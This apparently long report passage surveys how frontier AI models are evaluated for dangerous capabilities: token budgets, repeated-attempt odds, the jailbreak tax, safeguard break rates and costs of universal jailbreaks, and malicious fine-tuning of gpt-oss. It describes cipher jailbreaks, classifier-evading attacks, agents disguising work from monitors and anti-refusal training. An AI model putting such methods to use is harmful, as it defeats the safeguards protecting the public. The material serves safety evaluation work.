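Token budgets matter much more for recent models, at least in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models released up to November 2025. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase, about five points per doubling, is enough to take a model across a threshold.

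McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested whether this holds in other fields. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Points gained from the larger budget | Points gained from resubmitting |
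|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

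The two columns of gains overlap because later submissions use some of the extra tokens. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Even so, the gains differed greatly between benchmarks. More tokens barely raised HealthBench scores, even though the tested budget was more than 600 times the usual one. On the two software benchmarks, the usual budgets already captured most of the gain. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models in the comparison were still improving at 50 million tokens.

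McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when the model can do something useful with them, such as running code, searching or checking its own work. This would make cyber thresholds especially sensitive to the token budget, since it is usually clear straight away whether an attack has worked. The implication for question-based biology tests is less clear. HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of questions answered without tools, but extra tokens barely changed the score on one and raised it by 12 points on the other.

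The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If a developer keeps its budget fixed, its test may therefore miss more of each new model's ability.

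AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on two simulated networks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. These gains didn't require a technically sophisticated operator. AISI still caps some of its measurements at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap models solve so many tasks that their time horizons can't be calculated. The cap allows comparison between models, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of what any of them can do.

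There is also evidence that extra effort makes little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general scaffolds with the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. METR resampled the results many times to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it in 14.5% for GPT-5. Raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

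METR's result probably conflicts less with the AISI results than it seems to. METR started from a generous budget and scaffolds that already worked, and its tasks lean towards software. On software tasks, AISI found a gain of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found very little beyond that. The returns to elicitation seem to diminish at different points for different kinds of task. Evaluators can find that point only by increasing the budget until the score stops rising, which is why McFadyen and colleagues want them to publish the whole curve of score against budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the evaluators elicited them is only a claim about a test configuration.

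### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is slightly better than even in 35 attempts and about 87% in 100. The average run in AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 at the limit of 50 million tokens, so 100 runs would cost only around $1,000.

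Some developers give a model several attempts at each task. In a 2024 test of how well its models could act autonomously, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of succeeding on each attempt would pass such a task about half the time.

However, the formula can greatly overstate the danger, because it assumes that attempts are independent, and a model often makes the same mistake every time. A model that always solves 2 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 98 has an average success rate of 2%, as in the example above, but after 100 attempts at every task it has still solved only 2% of them. Real models fall somewhere in between. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model was repeating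 essentially the same answer.

Starting over avoids some of this repetition but leaves fewer tokens for each attempt. With the same total budget, ten short attempts solved 61% of Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 42% for one long attempt. But on FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

The attacker also has to recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9 points overstate what a real user would gain, because the scoring gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and the user would have to know which one. Someone attacking a computer can usually tell whether an attempt worked, but someone with 100 protocols for growing a pathogen would have to test them in a laboratory, which could take weeks for each. Automatic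 checks can also mislead. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

Finally, a failed attempt may alert the target. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the target and ending the attack. The chance of ever succeeding is then at most 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17%, no matter how many attempts the attacker plans. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same software avoids most of this risk, so the 87% is again the better estimate.

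### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see in a test

Repetition also matters when nobody is deliberately retrying, because a popular model answers so many requests. Suppose each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. A test with 1,000 of them would find nothing 99% of the time, but the full 100,000 would produce at least one dangerous answer about 63% of the time.

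Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from small tests. For each request they estimate an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If n requests have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

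This is the earlier formula, but the probability can vary between requests. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test will usually miss the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore take the ten highest probabilities in the test and convert each to a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous requests, these scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

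The main experiments included a weak attacker against the safeguards, a program that generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Another test, without an attacker, used varied instructions to the model and multiple-choice questions about matters such as seeking power. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05 in that test.

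Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing may still fail at larger scale, but not enough to settle a close decision about a threshold. The method also assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, whereas real attackers learn from refusals and change their approach. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models handle billions of requests a day.

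Similar calculations can help set the threshold itself. In the talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) discussed tests of whether models can sabotage the work they are helping with. He described collecting statistics on single interactions and using them to simulate a year of use, with hundreds of thousands of interactions. The team could then work backwards to the score at which a year's deployment would become dangerous. This justifies a threshold more clearly than picking a round number does, although Duvenaud acknowledged that the tests were still "toy" versions of the real problem.

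### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

The effort an evaluator needs to make depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. Josh Clymer's Redwood Research essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a test can put an upper limit on misuse only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer in number and individually less skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, a terrorist working alone probably can't either.

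The comparison should include money as well as skill. A cyber test that stops at 2.5 million tokens doesn't represent even an attacker with little money if $10 pays for a run 20 times as long. A well-funded test may go far beyond what a lone novice would manage, and its score is then better evidence of what organised groups could do.

The argument works best while the model stays on the developer's servers. Outsiders will keep finding better prompts and scaffolds, but the testers can read the same research, repeat the test from time to time and tell the developer to add protections if the score rises. Once the developer has published the model's parameters, the testers have to anticipate every improvement anyone might ever make to it. Clymer doubts that any team could represent "the entirety of the ML research community". A model published in early 2024, for example, was tested before developers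 widely trained models to reason at length, and anyone with the parameters could add that training later. Repeating the test would reveal the change, but by then nobody could withdraw the model.

### Do developers try hard enough?

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a 2024 checklist for developers, recommends allowing many attempts and reading the records of failed runs to find and fix spurious failures. It lists training the model on similar tasks as a bonus. One commenter objected that this training should be a basic requirement, because researchers have long used it to find the most a model can do on a given task.

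Much of the dispute concerned Anthropic's assurance in October 2024 that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The critic who wrote the checklist did not believe it. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied with a more precise claim, that there had been significant under-elicitation but the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would not have taken them across. The critic had already agreed that the risk of better elicitation taking the models across was low in that round of tests, so they disagreed mainly about how Anthropic had described its testing.

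The reply is sound when the distance to the threshold is clearly larger than the elicitation gap. But like a safety buffer, it works only if the developer knows roughly how large the gap is, and weak elicitation doesn't reveal that. The argument was plausible for 2024 models but is much harder to make for current ones, which are closer to the thresholds and, at least in cybersecurity, gain more from additional elicitation effort.

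Lack of time can be as much of an obstacle as lack of willingness. Outside evaluators who tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 had about ten days, apparently too little time to fix the spurious failures. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The evaluators concluded they could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

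## How much capability survives a jailbreak?

Evaluators can test a helpful-only model, but someone who wants harmful help from a commercial AI service usually has to jailbreak the released version. If jailbreaking makes the model less capable, tests of the helpful-only model overstate the help that person would get.

### Measuring the jailbreak tax

The jailbreak tax expresses the loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

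jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the model's score when it answers freely. For example, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It got 64.6% right normally and an average of 39.1% when jailbroken. The tax is the 25.5-point loss as a share of the baseline, or 39.5%.

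Multiple-choice tests like this one understate the jailbreak tax. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but guessing gives no such help to someone who asks an open question. Counting only the points above 25%, Haiku 4.5 fell from 39.6 to 14.1, a loss of 64%.

It is hard to measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's capability on harmful requests. Judging whether a bomb design would work takes expertise, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the model that doesn't refuse, so they usually have no baseline. They instead use harmless questions with known answers. The simplest method is to ask these questions using a jailbreak. The model would have answered them without one, so any drop in accuracy comes from the jailbreak.

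Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, came closer to a real attack by first making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama models to decline questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's own safety training by rewording school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. The model refused 93% of these. Because strange wording might itself make a problem harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model solved in that form.

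Nikolić and colleagues calculate the jailbreak tax only over questions that the jailbroken model answers. If they counted refusals as wrong answers, a jailbreak that often failed would seem to make the model less capable.

### Empty jailbreaks

Interest in the jailbreak tax began with doubts about published attacks, many with reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a claimed 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They argued that researchers often counted any non-refusal as a success. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that searched for refusal phrases rated answers 0.48 higher on average than human judges did.

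Souly and colleagues then ran two experiments to test whether jailbreaks reduce a model's ability. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so a worse answer meant a loss of ability. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting answers out of safety-trained models tended to reduce ability the most.

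That result covers typical jailbreaks, but an attacker doesn't have to use a typical one. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each harmful request, the average score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three safety-trained models they tested. A real attacker, though, would have to recognise which answer was best.

Other early evidence suggested that the tax could be close to zero. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) gave models simulated tools and 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger and placing an order. With a single jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82% on harmless versions. GPT-4o scored 84.2% compared with 89.9%, a tax of about 6%. However, the tasks were fairly easy, so a jailbroken model might have managed them even with reduced ability.

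Nikolić and colleagues compared eight kinds of attack and found that they reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its accuracy under one attack but almost none under others, including retraining the model to answer again. The training or instructions that made the model refuse had therefore not removed its ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy when attacked.

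How often an attack got past refusals did not predict its tax. One attack that preserved accuracy got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, while two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers more than 99% of the time. The tax also did not rise consistently as the mathematics problems got harder.

PAIR, the attack with the 91% loss, had been among the most effective in the tests by Souly and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, but the grading probably explains part of the conflict. Souly and colleagues scored answers for being specific and convincing, which a fluent wrong answer can be, while Nikolić and colleagues checked whether answers were correct.

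### Stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that bigger models have a lower jailbreak tax. For most attacks, the tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters as for the version with 8 billion. A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found a strong trend toward a lower tax in bigger models.

Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional red teams or from people who had reported them to Anthropic for a reward. For each combination, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since a real attacker would also adjust the prompt. The table shows the least capable model and the most capable setup, which was Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Jailbroken scores are averages over all the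 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Tax | Opus 4.6: normal | Opus 4.6: jailbroken | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology troubleshooting) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
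| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Mean | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

The models in between follow the same pattern. By the same calculation, the mean tax is about 24% for Sonnet 4, 19% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Opus 4.5.

CloningScenarios accounts for almost two thirds of the 7.7%, and without it the mean for Opus 4.6 would be 3.5%. It also shows that the tax can be misleading on its own, because the tax can rise even when the jailbroken model becomes more capable. With maximum thinking effort, the jailbroken score on this benchmark rose from 62.7% to 73.2%, but the tax rose from 17% to 25% because the normal score rose more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did normally.

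One reason stronger models lose less capability is that 19 of the 28 jailbreaks disguise text with a cipher, which weaker models often can't decode. Zhu and colleagues found that decoding success correlated strongly with success on the questions (r = 0.79) in the GPQA transcripts of three models.

This may also help explain the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues, who tested no cipher attacks. But the capability loss from jailbreaks without ciphers shrank too, mostly between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Perhaps all the Llama models, which date from 2024, were too weak to show the trend, but this is a guess because nobody has run the same attacks on both families.

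The tax also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. GPQA depends heavily on reasoning, since models score 25 points higher on it when they can reason before answering. On WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall, the difference is one point. Someone looking for facts would therefore lose less than someone who needs the model to work out a plan.

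With only five benchmarks, though, other differences between them could produce this pattern. Jailbreaks that add more text tend to reduce accuracy more, and the median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question but only about 1,300 to a WMDP Bio question.

The average tax matters less than the tax of attacks that work. Anthropic protects its stronger models with classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. When Zhu and colleagues tested 25 harmful biology requests on three protected models, the classifiers blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the requests through, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Another attack got 84% through on two of the models, with a tax of 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, combined high evasion with a low tax on all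 three models. It got 92% to 100% of the requests through with a tax below 5%, and the tax was about 2% for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Versions of this attack that evaded the classifiers better didn't reduce accuracy more, so defenders can't expect stronger attacks to weaken the model more.

### Agents may lose much more

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer tasks, in which a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 did open-ended biology research using tools and subordinate agents. The model scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced this score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the same model's mean loss was 8% to 15%.

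One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. If a jailbreak makes each step 2% less likely to succeed, and a task needs 20 steps to go right, the chance of finishing falls by about a third (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would lose less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors compound this way but did not test the idea.

The 40% figure is a rough guide at best, because each condition had only 30 tasks and the losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks were meant to disguise the agent's work from a monitor, but on average the agent kept up the disguise in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. A better attack might preserve more of the agent's ability, or it might reduce that ability further by keeping the whole task disguised.

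Boundary Point Jailbreaking also reduced capability much more here than on the question sets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they adapted the jailbreak, and expect that a real attacker would fix the problem.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found almost no capability loss in jailbroken agents in 2024, but their tasks were short and the agents did not have to evade a monitor. The two results are compatible if the loss grows with task length and the need for concealment.

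### Should a safety case rely on the tax?

Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable unless the developer has measured the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Since thresholds are defined without safeguards, that loss could reduce only the developer's estimate of residual risk.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if a misuser can get it to solve 50% of a set of tasks. If the model solves a share S under cooperative conditions and the jailbreak tax is T, the jailbroken model solves S × (1 − T). That is below 50% only if S is less than 50% / (1 − T).

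| Tax | Source of the figure | Cooperative scores that the tax brings below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, strongest attack | 50% to 51% |
| 7.7% | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, mean of 28 jailbreaks | 50% to 54% |
| 33.1% | Haiku 4.5, mean of 28 jailbreaks | 50% to 75% |
| 40% | Opus 4.6 as an agent, mean of nine jailbreaks | 50% to 83% |

Ignoring the jailbreak tax would rarely change the conclusion for a strong model answering questions, but it often could for an agent. The recommendation therefore matters most for agents, where the evidence is weakest. A developer that believed the 40% figure could treat a highly capable agent as safe based on a test that its designers call preliminary.

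Jailbreaks may reduce a model's capability more in real misuse than Zhu and colleagues measured. Their test was multiple choice, so a weakened model could still get some answers right by guessing. The questions were also harmless, so the test would miss any partial resistance a jailbroken model still shows to harmful requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, saw GPT-4o accept an instruction to write a post encouraging self-harm and then write one discouraging it. Zhu and colleagues also studied only Claude models, and the loss could be larger for other developers' models.

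Even so, the recommendation is right as a default. The attacker chooses the jailbreak, so the developer has little control over how much capability it removes. The loss also seems to shrink as models improve, so a safety case that relies on it could become wrong with the next release.

The drop in accuracy that a jailbreak causes may still give some protection in biology, where answers are slow to check. An attacker can spot a refusal and try again at once, but a wrong answer may waste weeks of laboratory work.

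### How often the safeguards break

The tax describes what happens after a jailbreak succeeds, and current models resist most attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming contests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. These are the results for three models that it tested in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
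|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Among the 24 models in Gray Swan's public contest that month, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The chance of a correct answer from one attempt is the break rate times the model's normal accuracy times the share of that accuracy left after the jailbreak tax. With a break rate of 2.9%, a normal accuracy of 90% and a tax of 2%, that chance is 2.6%. Almost all the protection here comes from the refusals and filters. Raising the tax to 40% would lower the chance only to 1.6%, while an attack that always got through would raise it to 88%.

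People can also try again. If attempts were independent, 24 attempts at a break rate of 2.9% would give an even chance of at least one break. But a poor attack may fail every time, and the developer may close the account. Skill also varies widely. Gray Swan counts 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, but only 1,179 of those people ever succeeded.

Some attackers look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many requests, so that they don't have to find a new one each time. Timm, Struppek and colleagues searched for these in July for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts had helped design.

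| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for an attacker using the same method, and there may be no universal jailbreak for that method to find. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, under which Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that ran the tests, cautions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that a model with no universal jailbreak in these results "is not certified secure".

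Whether a model's safeguards held also depends on what counts as breaking them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 under automated attack, and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either model, meaning one that works on 75% of the requests in a whole field. Both results can be true because an attack can succeed on some requests without reaching that threshold. Someone planning a weapon would need many related answers, so the stricter definition is closer to that threat, but a single harmful answer may be enough for a smaller crime.

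The effort needed to break the best safeguards has risen sharply. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes two models released six months apart, where experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also concludes that both human experts and automated attacks can consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, though with much more work than before.

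An attacker can also switch to a model with weaker safeguards. The attacker's best result is the highest jailbroken score among the models they can access, which may come from a slightly less capable model that costs $58 to break.

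## What can an attacker gain by retraining a model?

A jailbreak doesn't change the model, but someone who has the weights can retrain it and run it without a commercial service's filters and monitoring. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. To retrain a closed model, an attacker has to steal the weights or misuse a service that lets customers fine-tune it.

The released version's scores are therefore a poor guide to what such an attacker's model could do. Testing a helpful-only version accounts for the missing refusals, but not for any dangerous skill the attacker adds through malicious fine-tuning. Publishing the weights also brings residual risk close to inherent risk, because users can then do without most safeguards.

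### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. They retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They didn't retrain it for AI research because it was far below the High threshold in that area and they doubted a little extra training would change that.

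The assumed attacker is technically skilled, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect training data on dangerous subjects, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker still can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and so has a reason to start from someone else's model.

Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of malicious fine-tuning:

- **Anti-refusal training** rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions.
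- **Training in a dangerous field** aimed to raise the model's ability. For biology, the model practised using a web browser and answering expert questions. It also practised finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. For cyberattack, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

The table shows how the model did on four biology tests before and after retraining. The last column compares it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

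| Test | Expert level | Released model | Retrained model | Retrained model compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating a biological threat | 20% | 0% | Above expert level | Lower |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | Below expert level | Below expert level | Lower |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below expert level | Below expert level | One point higher |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below expert level | Below expert level | Lower |

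The released model scored 0% on the first test only because it refused to answer. A developer who saw only that score would not have known that the model could outperform human experts after retraining. The other three tests use harmless stand-in questions, which the released model mostly answered, so its scores on them were closer to its real ability.

On four further tests run with SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. It beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, but that gap is too small to mean much. In OpenAI's model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, o3 led on that test too.

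Retraining helped much less with cyberattacks. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the released one, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the retrained model was 3 points behind o3. On five simulated networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

Retraining helped more in biology than in cyber because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from using the browser. In the cyber tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of them. It mostly failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools, so a little more training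 on cyber problems did not fix these habits.

Wallace and colleagues also tried better scaffolding, training on another model's successful solutions, and other ways to improve the cyber score. None added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising, though they needed a lot of them. The estimate used a variant of the formula for repeated attempts, in which the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

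1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α allows for a model repeating the same mistake. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it were 0.5, 367 attempts would equal only about 19 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical on a private copy of the software, but hardly on a live system.

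These results probably understate the worst case somewhat. The training data were limited and included no real zero-days, and the scaffolding was basic. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try training the model on more biology texts, although OpenAI had removed roughly half the biology from some of the model's original training data. They doubt that adding it back would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

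### How the study affected the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyberattack, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training system. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

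Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, but they did not retrain those models and ran most of them without a browser, so they understated what an attacker could do with them. This matters less for the release decision than it may seem, because if the other models were more dangerous than they looked, gpt-oss added even less to the existing risk. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the other models could become, and one of them might have reached High with the same treatment.

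Comparing each model only with its rivals can also miss a gradual rise in capabilities, however good the tests are. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could raise capabilities to High or Critical without any single release making much difference. A developer therefore has to compare the retrained model with a fixed threshold as well.

That fixed threshold was the least transparent part of the study. METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. For example, OpenAI added the training on faulty protocols and reported refusals separately from other failures. But it did not publish clear criteria for rating a model High. After METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

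Outsiders can therefore see that the retrained model was generally a little weaker than o3, but not how far o3 was from High. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. In July 2025, weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI also began treating another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. The margin was probably not large, though it may have been adequate.

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns help for novices, who couldn't do this kind of retraining themselves. But one skilled team can retrain an open-weight model and publish the result for everyone. This is a good reason to assume a skilled attacker, perhaps a more capable one than OpenAI did. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on. The start-up might have no bad intentions, but OpenAI treated actors with more resources than its assumed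 attacker as out of scope.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The gpt-oss results are now more useful as an example of a method than as a guide to current risk. Both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss scored below 36.4% on the unpublished lab protocols, and a year later Astra scored 48.4%. OpenAI reused the worst-case estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss. Its reason was that the fine-tuning added no biology or cybersecurity data, but that wouldn't justify reusing the estimate for a new and stronger open-weight model.

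The best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which relies on estimates from 2024 and 2025. If that lag also holds for biology, open-weight models would have matched ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026, and would match Astra, released in September 2026, between March and September 2027. These dates are rough because the lag is based on general measures of capability, which may not reflect dangerous skills. But they suggest that some open-weight models available now could be at or above the High threshold in biology, at least once someone has removed their refusals.

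Few developers seem to test their models against tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings. Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, and only the developer of gpt-oss reported such a test. Others may have run tests without publishing them. Tampering is already a real threat in other areas. People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

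### Predicting unknown jailbreaks

Tampering may also help test closed models, whose attackers usually have only prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tampering can predict how well unfamiliar prompt attacks will work.

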